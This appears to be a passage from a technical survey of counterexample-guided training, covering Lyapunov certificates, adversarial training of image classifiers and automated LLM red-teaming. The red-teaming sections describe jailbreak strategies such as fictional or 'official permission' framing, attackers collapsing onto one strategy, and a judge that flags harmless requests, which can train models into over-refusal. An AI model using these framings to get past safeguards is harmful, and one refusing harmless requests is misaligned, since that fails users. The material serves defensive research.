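$$V_c(x) > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \nabla V_c(x) \cdot f(x, u) < 0$$

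where $f(x, u)$ is the direction in which the system moves. A demonstrator that gives bad advice can make the search fail, but it can't produce a wrong result, because the verifier checks each candidate without relying on the demonstrator. The researchers' earlier method, which used no demonstrations, ran out of time after two hours on every problem they tested.

Computing a centre of gravity takes too long, so the learner proposes the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the remaining region. Each cut reduces the volume of this ellipsoid to at most 8/9 of its previous value. If the $n$ coefficients start between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$, and the loop stops without a solution once the ellipsoid has less volume than a ball of radius $\delta$, it runs for at most about $8.5\,n \ln(\Delta/\delta)$ rounds. The bound in the first version of this work, *Learning Lyapunov (Potential) Functions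 from Counterexamples and Demonstrations* (2017), grew with $n^2$. For $n = 10$, $\Delta = 100$ and $\delta = 0.001$, the newer bound gives about 980 rounds. One system of this size, a cart that a rotating arm has to bring to rest, took 76 rounds.

The researchers also separated the effect of the proposal from that of the counterexample. As an alternative proposal, they used the centre of the largest ball that fits in the region, which is easier to compute but has no guarantee about volume. They also had the verifier return the worst violation instead of any violation. The table gives the rounds and total minutes for four of the eight problems.

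| System | Ball, any violation | Ellipsoid, any violation | Ellipsoid, worst violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with rotating arm | 185 rounds, 10 min | 76 rounds, 8 min | 36 rounds, 14 min |
| Two bicycle robots | 759 rounds, 127 min | 81 rounds, 46 min | 66 rounds, 133 min |
| Ducted fan, forward flight | 676 rounds, 21 min | 64 rounds, 10 min | 16 rounds, 16 min |
| Ducted fan, hovering | 499 rounds, 90 min | 116 rounds, 54 min | 75 rounds, 82 min |

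Switching from the ball to the ellipsoid reduced the rounds in all eight problems and the time in six. With the ellipsoid, searching for the worst violation reduced the rounds but increased the time in all eight, much as Boetius and colleagues found on their larger networks. So it was usually faster to put the effort into the proposal and accept whatever counterexample came back.

*Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis* (Hsieh, Waga and Suenaga, 2025) uses another centre, the *analytic centre*, which is roughly the point with the largest product of distances to all the cuts. It is simple to compute, but its guarantee is much weaker. For ten parameters between 0 and 1 and a ball of radius 0.001, the paper's bound is about three billion rounds, compared with about 149 for the centre of gravity. The bound is very pessimistic, though.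 In Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan's tests, the analytic centre took 95 rounds on the cart, only 19 more than the ellipsoid.

Like slack, all these methods guarantee termination but can miss a correct candidate. If the loop stops without finding one, this shows only that no ball of correct candidates remains. *Learning fixed-complexity polyhedral Lyapunov functions from counterexamples* (2022) uses the same test for piecewise linear functions. A failure there rules out only functions that would still work after any small change to their coefficients, so a function that needs exact coefficients could still exist.

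### Giving more weight to images near the boundary

Researchers have also tried to use distance from the boundary to decide which images matter most when training image classifiers, where there is no convex set to cut. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) proposes a method, GAIRAT, to address a problem in ordinary adversarial training. As the network improves, attacks fail on more of the training images. These images then dominate the average loss, and the few on which attacks still succeed have little influence on training.

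GAIRAT estimates an image's distance from the boundary by counting the steps, $\kappa$, that PGD needs before the network gives a wrong answer. If the attack may take at most $K$ steps, the weight of the image is

$$\omega = \frac{1 + \tanh\left(\lambda + 5\,(1 - 2\kappa/K)\right)}{2}$$

where $\lambda$ is a setting. With $\lambda = 0$ and $K = 10$, an image that the network already gets wrong has a weight of almost 1. The weight is 0.98 after three steps, 0.5 after five and 0.02 after seven. The learner then rescales the weights so that they average 1 in each batch. In some of the experiments, all images had equal weight for the first 30 epochs, because the distance means little while the boundary is still poor.

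On small colour photographs, geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training raised accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack to 53.76%, from 46.73% with standard adversarial training, and lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by only about one point. But Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, showed that much of this gain was illusory. They multiplied the network's scores by ten before the attack computed its loss, which changes the gradients the attack follows but can't change which label scores highest.

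| Training method | PGD | PGD with scores multiplied by ten |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 46.73% | 52.61% |
| Friendly adversarial training | 46.79% | 68.63% |
| GAIRAT | 53.76% | 43.89% |

A network's robustness should be judged by its accuracy against the strongest attack. That attack was ordinary PGD for the first two methods and the scaled version for GAIRAT. By this measure, GAIRAT was almost three points below standard training. That gap may partly reflect different training runs, since Hitaj and colleagues retrained GAIRAT but used public copies of the other networks. GAIRAT's own ten-point drop is harder to explain that way. Running ordinary PGD for 200 steps had barely lowered its accuracy, so more steps alone would not have exposed the problem. The GAIRAT paper acknowledges that the method does not perform equally well against all attacks.

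The weights also depend on PGD. If misleading gradients cause the attack to fail, $\kappa$ is high even for an image close to the boundary, so GAIRAT gives that image almost no weight.

### Training on the nearest wrong input

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, use the distance itself. They define an image's margin as the length of the shortest alteration that makes the network answer wrongly:

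$$d_\theta(x, y) = \min \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that the network mislabels } x + \delta$$

Their method, *Max-Margin Adversarial* training, minimises

$$\sum_{i \in S^+} \max\{0,\ d_{\max} - d_\theta(x_i, y_i)\} + \beta \sum_{j \in S^-} \ell(f_\theta(x_j), y_j)$$

where $S^+$ contains the images that the network labels correctly before any alteration, $S^-$ contains the rest, and $\ell$ is an ordinary loss. The first sum pushes each margin up until it reaches $d_{\max}$, and $\beta$ balances the two sums.

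Ding and colleagues prove that gradient descent can increase the margin by lowering the loss at the nearest wrong input, if there is a single nearest one. Lowering the loss at a fixed distance can instead reduce the margin. Suppose that altering an image by $\delta$ in one direction gives a loss of $\delta - 2$, and the network is wrong once the loss reaches zero, so the margin is 2. Standard training with a limit of 8 uses only the loss at $\delta = 8$, which is 6. An update could lower it to 4 by changing the loss to $\delta - 4$, which raises the margin to 4. But it could also change the loss to $\frac{4}{7}(\delta - 1)$, which is also 4 at $\delta = 8$ but cuts the margin to 1. As long as the loss still rises with $\delta$, an update that lowers the loss at $\delta = 2$ must increase the margin.

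In general, standard training raises a lower bound on an image's margin if the limit is smaller than the margin, and an upper bound if the limit is larger. Raising an upper bound may not increase the margin at all. Ding and colleagues measured the margins of 500 training photographs, using straight-line distance. After standard training with a limit of 2.5, 37.8% of the photographs had margins below 0.05, compared with 20.4% after training with their method.

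Finding the nearest wrong input exactly is intractable, so the searcher runs PGD, then searches the line from the original image to the altered one for the point where the model's answer changes. The table gives results for limits on the change per pixel.

| Training method | Unaltered | Attack limit 8/255 | Attack limit 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, limit 8/255 | 85.14% | 46.47% | 12.33% |
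| Standard, limit 16/255 | 68.86% | 46.09% | 22.73% |
| Standard, limit 24/255 | 10.90% | 10.34% | 10.00% |
| Limit growing to 24/255 | 58.36% | 41.13% | 23.76% |
| Max-margin, $d_{\max}$ = 12/255 | 88.59% | 43.42% | 11.45% |
| Max-margin, $d_{\max}$ = 32/255 | 84.36% | 47.18% | 18.91% |

At the usual limit of 8/255, max-margin training gained less than a point over standard training, but it removed the need to guess the right limit. Standard training with a limit of 24/255 scored 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes, whereas max-margin training still worked with $d_{\max}$ at 32/255. Standard training also worked at 24/255 when the limit grew from zero over 50 epochs, although Pang and colleagues found that a similar schedule made almost no difference at ordinary limits. TRADES, a rival method with about the same accuracy on unaltered photographs, did better than max-margin training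 against attacks up to 12/255 and worse against larger ones.

These numbers come from a tougher test than GAIRAT's. Ding and colleagues counted a photograph as correctly classified only if it withstood 320 attacks, most of them built against other networks. They also tried a gradient-free attack on 100 photographs, and it succeeded on none that PGD had failed to break. But they did not run AutoAttack, so the true figures may be lower.

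### Which boundary the counterexample is near

A counterexample can lie near the candidate's boundary or near the target's. In the class of 100 thresholds, each candidate accepts every whole number from its threshold upwards. If the candidate's threshold is 10 and the target's is 37, the candidate is wrong on the numbers from 10 to 36. The counterexample 10, at the candidate's boundary, rules out only the thresholds up to 10, while 36, at the target's boundary, rules out every threshold up to 36. A learner that always proposes the lowest remaining threshold needs 27 counterexamples to get from 10 to 37 if the searcher always returns the number nearest the candidate's boundary, but only one if the searcher returns 36.

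How much this matters depends on how the learner corrects its mistake. A learner that proposes the middle of the remaining thresholds would jump from 10 to about 55 even after the unhelpful counterexample. The perceptron gains at least $\gamma$ from every mistake, however slight. Gradient training doesn't stop as soon as the answer becomes right, so a barely wrong image can move the network's boundary well past that image. Counterexamples near the candidate's boundary can therefore work in adversarial training, even though they stall a learner that makes the smallest possible correction.

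They still don't show where the boundary should end up. For photographs, it should lie where people would start to see a different object, and the nearest wrong input shows only that the network's boundary is too close to the original. The developers have to decide how far to move it by choosing $d_{\max}$ or the pixel limit. Larger alterations would locate the right boundary more precisely, but they are also more likely to change what people see, as some did in Tramèr and colleagues' experiments with handwritten digits.

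## Diversity across kinds of failure

Size, severity and margin describe a single counterexample, but a model usually trains on hundreds or thousands, and how much each one helps depends on what the model has already learned from the others. The *diversity* of a set of counterexamples is the number of different kinds of failure it covers. Zorz describes two attack collections, the larger of which produced the weaker defence in most versions of the experiment. This could happen if many of its attacks exploited the same weakness.

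Jha and Seshia's learner can find a square on a grid from four counterexamples if there is one for each side, but counterexamples directly above the square can correct only the top edge, however many there are. A neural network may need several versions of the same failure, because it can learn to resist the exact wording of one attack and still fail on a paraphrase. But the tenth version probably teaches it less than the first attack of a new kind would.

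### Measuring diversity

Researchers have no direct way to count kinds of failure in text, so they use substitutes. The most common is the average distance between pairs of attacks. A sentence encoder turns each attack into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The cosine distance between two embeddings is 0 if they point in the same direction and grows as the directions diverge.

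A second measure is the number of clusters. *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) groups successful attacks whose similarity exceeds 0.7 and counts the groups. A third measure needs a list of categories. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) uses a grid of ten kinds of harm by ten styles of attack and counts how many of the 100 cells contain an attack.

These measures can disagree. Suppose one set contains ten attacks that all present a harmful request as research for a work of fiction, but in such different words that every pair is 0.5 apart. A second set contains five copies of one such attack and five copies of an attack that claims official permission. The copies are 0 apart and the two kinds are 0.8 apart, so the average over all 45 pairs is 0.44. The first set has the higher average distance and ten clusters instead of two, but only the list of categories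 ranks the sets correctly, because the first set covers one style of attack and the second covers two.

*Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem with real attackers. Two methods produced attacks with fairly high embedding distances, but nearly all the attacks from each method belonged to a single category of harm. The paper therefore also reports a *categorical distance*, the share of attack pairs whose categories differ. This measure depends on having the right categories, and the paper's categories describe the harm requested, not the technique used to get it.

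Formal verification can offer something more exact. *Hyperlyve*, for instance, returns a counterexample from every region in which the candidate violates the specification.

### An early test with pictures of cars

Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, studied the diversity of counterexamples for a network that finds cars in pictures of roads. A program generated the pictures from 14 settings, including the background, the positions of the cars and the brightness. Because the program placed the cars, it could label them correctly. A picture was a counterexample if the network's precision (the share of its detections that were real cars) or recall (the share of real cars it found) on that picture was below 75%.

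The researchers first trained the network on 1,500 pictures, then added 750 counterexamples, chosen in one of four ways, and trained it again. Random sampling draws the settings independently, while a Halton sequence spreads them more evenly. A third method draws at random but keeps the counterexamples at least 0.5 apart, on a scale that combines differences in all the settings. The cross-entropy method repeatedly shifts its sampling towards settings that have produced failures. The table gives results on a test set with equal numbers of new counterexamples from each method.

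| Pictures added to the training set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 76.3% |
| Ordinary cropping, flipping and blurring | 69.9% | 81.4% |
| 750 random counterexamples | 77.0% | 88.2% |
| 750 from a Halton sequence | 79.8% | 88.3% |
| 750 at least 0.5 apart | 76.7% | 88.2% |
| 750 from the cross-entropy method | 78.4% | 78.7% |

Recall was almost ten points lower with the cross-entropy method than with random sampling. *VERIFAI* (2019), a toolkit that includes the same training scheme, describes samplers that learn from earlier results as an efficient source of similar counterexamples, which fits this result. Increasing diversity beyond that of random sampling helped much less. The Halton sequence raised precision by 2.8 points but took 92 seconds per counterexample instead of 30, and the minimum distance brought no improvement.

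Dreossi and colleagues also tabulated which features recurred among the failures, such as unusual car designs and detailed backgrounds. When they searched only among pictures with these features, 10,000 tries produced 329 counterexamples, compared with 103 for random sampling. Training on 250 of the targeted pictures gave a precision of 76.6% and a recall of 88.1%, about the same as training on 750 random ones. Developers who already know several patterns of failure may therefore do better to target them than to spread the training set evenly.

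### Why a successful attacker repeats itself

Random sampling never loses its variety, but an attacker that learns from its successes can. Many recent attackers learn by *group relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO. The attacker writes a group of attacks for the same harmful request, and attack $i$ earns a reward $r_i$. Its *advantage* is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. Training makes attacks with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and four attacks out of 16 succeed. Each success then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. These numbers are the same whether the four successes use four strategies or repeat one.

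A small difference in success rates can then grow into a large difference in use. Suppose an attacker starts by using two strategies equally often, one of which succeeds 60% of the time and the other 50%. If each round of training changed their frequencies in proportion to their success rates, the ratio between them would grow by a factor of 1.2 per round. After 24 rounds the first strategy would make up almost 99% of the attacks, although the second would still work half the time. If the defender then learned to resist the first strategy, the second would become more rewarding, but the attacker would hardly ever try it.

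### AdvGRPO

Bullwinkel and colleagues observed such a collapse in June 2026 with AdvGRPO, their method for training an attacker and a defender together. The attacker first trains alone against GPT-4.1, because a defender that faces only weak attacks learns little. The two models then take turns training for ten steps each. The attacker's reward combines how harmful the reply is with how well the prompt keeps to the request and the assigned strategy. The training program rescales each part of the reward separately before adding them, so that a part with little variation still counts.

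The method produced strong attackers. An attacker with 14 billion parameters that could send several messages in a conversation got harmful replies from GPT-4.1 for 91% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard collection, up from 60% before training.

The table gives attack success rates against a defender with 7 billion parameters, so lower numbers are better. The Self-RedTeam method comes from *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, and AdvGame comes from *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*. The DAN column uses prompts people had shared online for getting around a chatbot's rules.

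| Defender's training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 23.7% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 22.0% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 1.2% |
| AdvGRPO, 7-billion attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 2.0% |
| AdvGRPO, 14-billion attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 1.7% |

With the larger attacker, AdvGRPO cut the attack success rate by three quarters on HarmBench but by only about two fifths on DAN. Meanwhile, the attacker had settled on one approach, nearly always presenting the harmful request as research for a thriller or a crime novel.

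Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two remedies that act on *entropy*, a measure of how unpredictable the attacker's next word is. The first adds a reward for unpredictability at the start of each attack. The average embedding distance rose from 0.30 to 0.34, but the success rate fell from 83.9% to 73.4%, and a larger reward made the text incoherent. The new attacks mentioned documentaries, screenplays and training courses as well as novels, but still wrapped the request in an innocent fictional or professional purpose, so varying the words was evidently not enough to change the strategy. The second remedy, which rebalances the updates to keep entropy steady, changed neither the success rate nor the embedding distance.

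The researchers suggest that the narrow attacks may explain the defender's weakness on DAN. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by training a defender on more varied attacks. AdvGame's defender did much better on DAN, but AdvGame uses a different training algorithm, and the comparison doesn't cover how varied its attacks were.

### Tava's reproduction

In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) tested whether the collapse would happen again with a different defender and a simpler reward. The attacker earned 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. In each update, it wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests. After every two updates, the defender trained on some of the successful attacks. Tava ran the experiment three times, with 24 attacker updates in each run.

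To track diversity, the attacker also wrote eight attacks for each of 26 other requests after every update. Tava divided the average embedding distance between attacks on the same request by the same average for the untrained attacker. A value of 1 means the attacks are as varied as they were before training.

The diversity measure ended at 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 in the three runs. Over the same period, the share of requests for which the first attack worked on the original defender rose from 4% to 85% in the first run, and from zero to 58% and 77% in the others. Diversity fell overall, but in one run the measure rose to 1.66 after two updates, so a short experiment could have suggested that training makes attacks more varied.

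Part of the fall comes from the measure, because the attacks grew longer during training and the encoder tends to place longer texts closer together. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, the three values were 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. Tava also decided to stop after 24 updates after seeing most of the results, which can make the fall look more certain than it is.

A program sorted the successful attacks into families by strategy. Hypothetical and fictional framing grew from 14% of successes in the first three updates to 63% in the last three, much as in Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiment. The runs differed, with this family accounting for 79% of successes at the end of the first run and 32% at the end of the third, where three other families accounted for most of the rest. The embedding measure gave both runs the same score, although the third run still used several strategies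 and its attacks were repetitive only within each one.

### Where the narrowing begins

A defender that learns to block most attacks might force the attacker to rely on the few that still work. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tested this by comparing the original set-up with one that had a fixed defender. A third set-up halved the size of the attacker's learning steps.

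| Set-up | Diversity after 12 updates | Diversity after 24 updates | Successful attacks after 24 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models train | 0.891 | 0.552 | 84% |
| Defender never changes | 0.496 | 0.519 | 67% |
| Attacker's steps halved | 0.995 | 0.705 | 53% |

The attacker's attempts became less diverse even against an unchanging defender, and did so sooner than against a changing one. Smaller steps delayed this loss of diversity but also slowed the attacker's progress. The exact timing means little because each set-up was run only once, and chance alone can produce sizeable differences. The first two set-ups were identical until after the second update, yet their diversity already differed by 0.16 by then.

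The remaining evidence suggests that the reward made the attacks less diverse. In all 72 updates of the three earlier runs, the successful attacks were more similar to one another than the full set of attacks on the same requests, so rewarding success favored a narrower group. A new attack was also 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed if the most similar attack from the previous round had succeeded. Late in the run in which both models trained, the most common opening words had spread to more than 80% of attacks. Attacks with that opening succeeded 62% of the time, and the others 52%. These figures are close to those in the example with two strategies.

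Tava concludes that the success-only reward is the likely cause but hasn't confirmed it by changing the reward. The favoured attacks may not be better at producing harm, because the same automated judge decided which attacks succeeded and may be more likely to count replies to that kind of prompt as successes.

### Reserving a place for each kind of attack

Samvelyan and colleagues' method, *Rainbow Teaming*, stores one attack in each of the 100 cells of their grid, which prevents one strategy from taking over. In each round, the program picks a stored attack at random and a different cell to fill, favoring cells whose current attacks are weak. A language model rewrites the attack to fit the new cell's kind of harm and style. The target model answers, and a judge compares its reply with the reply to the attack already in that cell. The cell keeps the attack that drew the more harmful reply.

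After 2,000 rounds against a Llama 2 chat model, about 92% of the stored attacks worked. Moving attacks between cells also helped the search reach new places. In a related search for trivia questions that a model answers wrongly, reusing stored questions filled 97% of the grid, while writing every question from scratch filled 90%.

A full grid can still contain the same attack many times, because one prompt may fit several cells with small changes. Samvelyan and colleagues therefore discard a rewritten attack if it shares too much wording with its source. Without this filter, the attacks' success rate rose to 99%, but a measure of their shared wording rose from 0.42 to 0.79. *RainbowPlus* (2025) later changed the archive so that a cell can hold several attacks.

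Samvelyan and colleagues also used the attacks for training. They ran the search 15 times, trained the model to refuse the attacks from 12 of the runs, and tested it on those from the other three. The attacks' success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when they ran a new search against the retrained model, 39% of the attacks it found worked. The grid had covered the attacks this method tends to find against the original model, and many others remained.

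### Rewards for novelty

Another remedy adds a reward for attacks that differ from earlier ones, usually measured by embedding distance. The results so far are poor. Kwon and colleagues generated 1,024 attacks with each of several methods. An attacker trained only for success succeeded 91.7% of the time, but the more than 900 successful attacks fell into three clusters. Adding a novelty reward increased the number of clusters to four and lowered the success rate to 36.8%.

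In Yun and colleagues' examples, an attacker with a novelty reward produced many differently worded questions about breaking into computer networks. A reward based on embeddings has the same weakness as a measure based on embeddings, because the attacker can earn the reward by changing the wording. Bullwinkel and colleagues propose rewarding new strategies instead, but haven't tried it.

### Retraining the target during the search

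*Active Attacks* removes the reward for repetition by changing the target. At regular intervals, it trains the target to refuse all the attacks found so far and resets the attacker to its starting state, so that the attacker doesn't keep returning to the same attacks. Easy failures disappear first, and the attacker has to look for harder ones. In the examples that Yun and colleagues list, the attacks covered six of 11 categories of harm, while each rival method covered only one. Diversity levelled off after about five rounds of retraining, which added only 6% to the training time.

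Bullwinkel's and Tava's defenders also kept learning, but their attackers' attacks still became less varied. The reset may explain the difference, since those attackers kept what they had learned from one round to the next. Tava's defender also trained for only about 12 steps per update, and most of the attacker's training attacks still succeeded at the end. Wallace and colleagues instead vary the target by training GPT-Red against a population of defenders.

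### Sampling in proportion to the reward

Yun and colleagues' attacker learns with a *generative flow network*, or GFlowNet, which is trained to produce each attack with a probability proportional to its reward, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the attacks with the highest reward. In the example with two strategies, rewards of 0.6 and 0.5 would lead to a split of about 55% to 45%, and further training wouldn't widen the gap. Practical versions can exaggerate differences in reward, which makes the split less even.

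To turn rewards into probabilities, the usual training method has to estimate the total reward of all possible attacks. This number is very hard to estimate for text, and Kwon and colleagues blame bad estimates for unstable training and loss of variety. Their Stable-GFlowNet avoids the estimate by comparing attacks in pairs. For attacks $y_1$ and $y_2$ it minimises

$$\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_1)}{\pi_\theta(y_2)} - \log \frac{R(y_1)}{R(y_2)}\right]^2$$

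where $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the probability that the attacker writes $y$ and $R(y)$ is the reward. The total would divide both probabilities, so it cancels. For rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, the expression is zero when the attacker is 1.2 times as likely to write the first attack. Kwon and colleagues prove that the loss reaches zero for all pairs exactly when every probability is proportional to its reward.

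The method also ignores pairs with nearly equal rewards, since the difference may be noise, and gives no reward to prompts that contain very improbable words. The judge gives some gibberish a modest harm score, so without a safeguard like the second rule, the attackers learned to write gibberish and found no working attacks.

Stable-GFlowNet's successful attacks formed 134 clusters, compared with about 18 for an ordinary GFlowNet, at a similar success rate of just over 90%. Pairwise comparison accounts for only part of the increase. With the ordinary objective and a common safeguard that keeps the attacker's text close to what the original model would write, attacks formed 14 clusters. Replacing that safeguard with the rule about improbable words raised the number to 67. Adding pairwise comparison then raised it to 108, and also ignoring small differences raised it to 121.

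### Training on one method's attacks and facing another's

More clusters and fuller grids are evidence that a searcher finds more kinds of failure. To find out whether the learner benefits, Yun et al. and Kwon et al. trained copies of a model to refuse attacks, using a different attack method for each copy, then tested each copy on attacks from the other methods.

Yun and colleagues did this with four small models. On average, attacks from *Active Attacks* succeeded 28% of the time against copies trained on ordinary GFlowNet attacks, while GFlowNet attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time against copies trained on *Active Attacks*. For one model the figures were 31.28% and 0.07%, which the paper presents as a gain of more than 400 times. The smaller figure is less than one attack in 1,024, so the ratio is very unstable, but the difference between the two figures is clear. Novelty rewards again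 made little difference. *Active Attacks* succeeded 49% of the time against copies trained on attacks from the novelty method and 55% against those trained on attacks from a plain reinforcement-learning method.

The attacks were also useful for other models. Yun and colleagues collected attacks on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and used them to train nine others with up to 70 billion parameters. After training on *Active Attacks*, each of the nine resisted at least 97% of the test attacks on average. After they were trained on ordinary GFlowNet attacks instead, the nine models' averages ranged from 56% to almost 100%.

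The next table shows part of Kwon and colleagues' test. Each row is a copy of the same model, and the last three columns give the success rates of three methods against it. Jailbreak-R1 is a larger attacker that the researchers used as published, without training it on this target.

| Source of the training attacks | Clusters found | GFlowNet attacks | Rainbow Teaming attacks | Stable-GFlowNet attacks |
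|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 93.8% | 66.1% | 92.6% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 33 | 64.1% | 1.8% | 83.2% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 75 | 19.9% | 0.5% | 56.3% |
| GFlowNet | 18 | 4.7% | 0.3% | 22.5% |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 134 | 0.03% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

The method with the most clusters produced the strongest defence, but the other methods' defences don't rank by number of clusters. The ordinary GFlowNet found the fewest clusters, yet training on its attacks protected the model far better than training on those from Rainbow Teaming or Jailbreak-R1. Rainbow Teaming's attacks may have helped less because they all come from a fixed grid, which leaves out any harm or style not listed in advance. Kwon and colleagues use the grid to explain a different result, that these attacks rarely work on models trained to resist similar topics or styles. Jailbreak-R1's attacks were varied, but only about 75 of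 1,024 worked, so its collection held few counterexamples. The two GFlowNet attackers also started from the same model, so their attacks may be similar in ways that a count of clusters doesn't measure.

These tests therefore compare whole methods, which differ in success rate and style as well as in diversity. Dreossi and colleagues' experiment with cars isolates diversity better, because every set contained 750 genuine counterexamples. A sampler that concentrated on known failures left the network with much lower recall, but spreading the pictures more evenly than chance improved recall only slightly. If attacks on language models behave the same way, most of the benefit would come from keeping the attacks from clustering on a few failures, and spreading them as evenly as possible would matter less.

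The success rates after training are also probably too low, because the attackers had learned on the original model and couldn't adapt to the retrained copies. Adapting the attacks can raise the success rate considerably. In Rainbow Teaming, it rose from 0.3% on held-out attacks to 39% in a new search.

Pushing an attacker towards new kinds of failure can also lead it to cases the judge gets wrong. The attacks that Yun and colleagues list include a question about the standard treatment for tetanus and a request to research the laws against assault in Spain. The judge marked the replies as unsafe advice, and the method trains the target to refuse every prompt it collects. The retrained target's scores on six general benchmarks hardly changed, but none of them measures how often a model refuses harmless requests.

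## Loops that end in a proof

A loop proves its final candidate correct only if three conditions hold, however varied its counterexamples are. The developers must have written a formal specification, so that every output either meets it or breaks it. The searcher must be a verifier, which finds a violation whenever one exists. And the loop must end with a candidate in which the verifier finds no violation. If the loop stops because time has run out, the final candidate has fewer known failures but has not been proved correct.

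A training loss of zero can't replace a verifier. Zhong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *PolarNet*, describe a controller that can reach zero loss and still not work. Training fits the controller together with a function $V$ that should fall until the system reaches its target, and the loss penalises only states where $V$ rises. In their example, the state is a single number $x$, the target is 0 and $V(x) = x^2 + \sin^2(\pi x)$, which has a second low point near $x = 0.90$. A system that starts at $x = 1$ can slide down to that point and stay there if the controller gives it no push. $V$ never rises along the way, so the loss is zero, but the system never reaches 0. A verifier that requires $V$ to fall everywhere except at the target would return the second low point as a counterexample.

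### Finite and infinite sets of candidates

The loop is guaranteed to end if the learner chooses from a finite set of candidates and each choice fits every counterexample received so far. Each counterexample rules out at least the candidate that failed, so the learner never proposes it again. With $N$ candidates, the loop ends after at most $N$ counterexamples, either because a candidate has been proven correct or because every candidate has been ruled out.

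A finite set of inputs also limits the number of counterexamples, because an input can't be a counterexample twice if every later candidate has to handle it correctly. The sketch that isolates the rightmost 0 of a four-bit word has two holes with 16 possible values each, which gives 256 candidates. But there are only 16 possible inputs, so the loop needs at most 16 counterexamples. Such limits are often far too high to predict when a loop will end. For the AES problem of Solar-Lezama and colleagues, the number of candidates has almost 10,000 digits, but the loop took 655 rounds.

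With infinitely many candidates, a learner can keep ruling them out without ever reaching a correct one, as the one-parameter model did when it approached $1/2$. A neural network on a computer has finitely many possible parameter settings, but most training loops still aren't guaranteed to end, because gradient steps may leave old counterexamples uncorrected. Developers who want a proof about a neural network usually run the loop and see whether it ends.

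### Lyapunov functions

Zhong and colleagues wanted $V$ to be a Lyapunov function, like those that Chang and colleagues trained. The conditions for such a function are a common formal specification for controllers. Suppose a list of numbers $x$, such as angles and speeds, describes the state of a system, and the state changes at the rate $f(x)$. The target is an *equilibrium*, a state in which the system stays put, and engineers usually choose their coordinates so that it lies at 0. A Lyapunov function shrinks along every path to the equilibrium:

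$$V(0) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \ \text{ and } \ \nabla V(x) \cdot f(x) < 0 \ \text{ for every other } x \text{ in the region}$$

The gradient $\nabla V$ contains the rate at which $V$ rises in each direction, so $\nabla V \cdot f$ is the rate at which $V$ changes as the system moves. The system must approach the target as long as it stays in the region where these conditions hold.

The following system has two state variables, and no polynomial is a Lyapunov function for it over the whole plane:

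$$\dot{x}_1 = -x_1 + x_1x_2, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = -x_2$$

The dots mark rates of change. Suppose both variables range from −10 to 10 and the learner tries $V = |x_1| + c\,|x_2|$, starting with $c = 1$. Where both variables are positive, $V$ changes at the rate $x_1x_2 - x_1 - c\,x_2$. At the state $(3, 2)$ the rate is $6 - 3 - 2 = 1$, so $V$ rises there and the state is a counterexample.

### Checking a network region by region

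The verifier in *Hyperlyve* checks Lyapunov functions $V$ that are ReLU networks. Each first-layer neuron switches between zero and a positive output along a flat surface. These surfaces cut the state space into regions, and each later layer cuts those regions into smaller ones. Within a region no neuron switches, so $V$ is a linear function plus a constant. For example, four ReLU neurons can compute $|x_1| + c\,|x_2|$. They switch on the two axes, so the regions are the four quadrants.

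The verifier lists the regions by starting in one, crossing each of its sides into the neighbouring regions, and repeating the process there. It records which neurons are on in each region so it doesn't visit any twice. Different processors can work on different regions, because a later layer divides each region independently of the others.

The positivity check needs only the corners of each region, because a linear function reaches its minimum over a region at a corner. The decrease check is harder because $f$ can vary in a complicated way within a region, even though $\nabla V$ is constant there. The verifier first runs a quick local search from the middle of the region. If that finds no violation, it computes an upper bound on how fast $V$ could rise and splits the region into smaller pieces to tighten the bound. It continues until the bound is below zero on every piece or it finds a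 counterexample.

With $c = 1$, the example fails in the two quadrants where $x_2$ is positive and passes in the other two. This verifier returns a counterexample from each failing region, whereas many verifiers would stop after finding one. The paper's illustration uses the same system with a network of eight neurons, and ten of the 16 regions failed.

The verifier returns the first violation of the decrease condition that it finds in a region, so the learner moves this counterexample to the local worst point before training on it. From $(3, 2)$, the rate at which $V$ rises grows as either variable increases, so the search climbs to the corner $(10, 10)$, where the rate is 80 instead of 1. Correcting the original counterexample requires $c > 1.5$, while correcting the new one requires $c > 9$, which is enough for the whole box. Because the search is only local, it takes far less time than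 proving which violation is the worst.

The learner keeps its counterexamples from round to round and mixes them with fresh samples from the whole box. Its loss also penalises states that only just meet the conditions, which encourages slack but does not enforce it. For the decrease condition, a state where $V$ is constant adds 0.087 to the total penalty, while a state where $V$ falls at a rate of 0.5 adds only 0.002.

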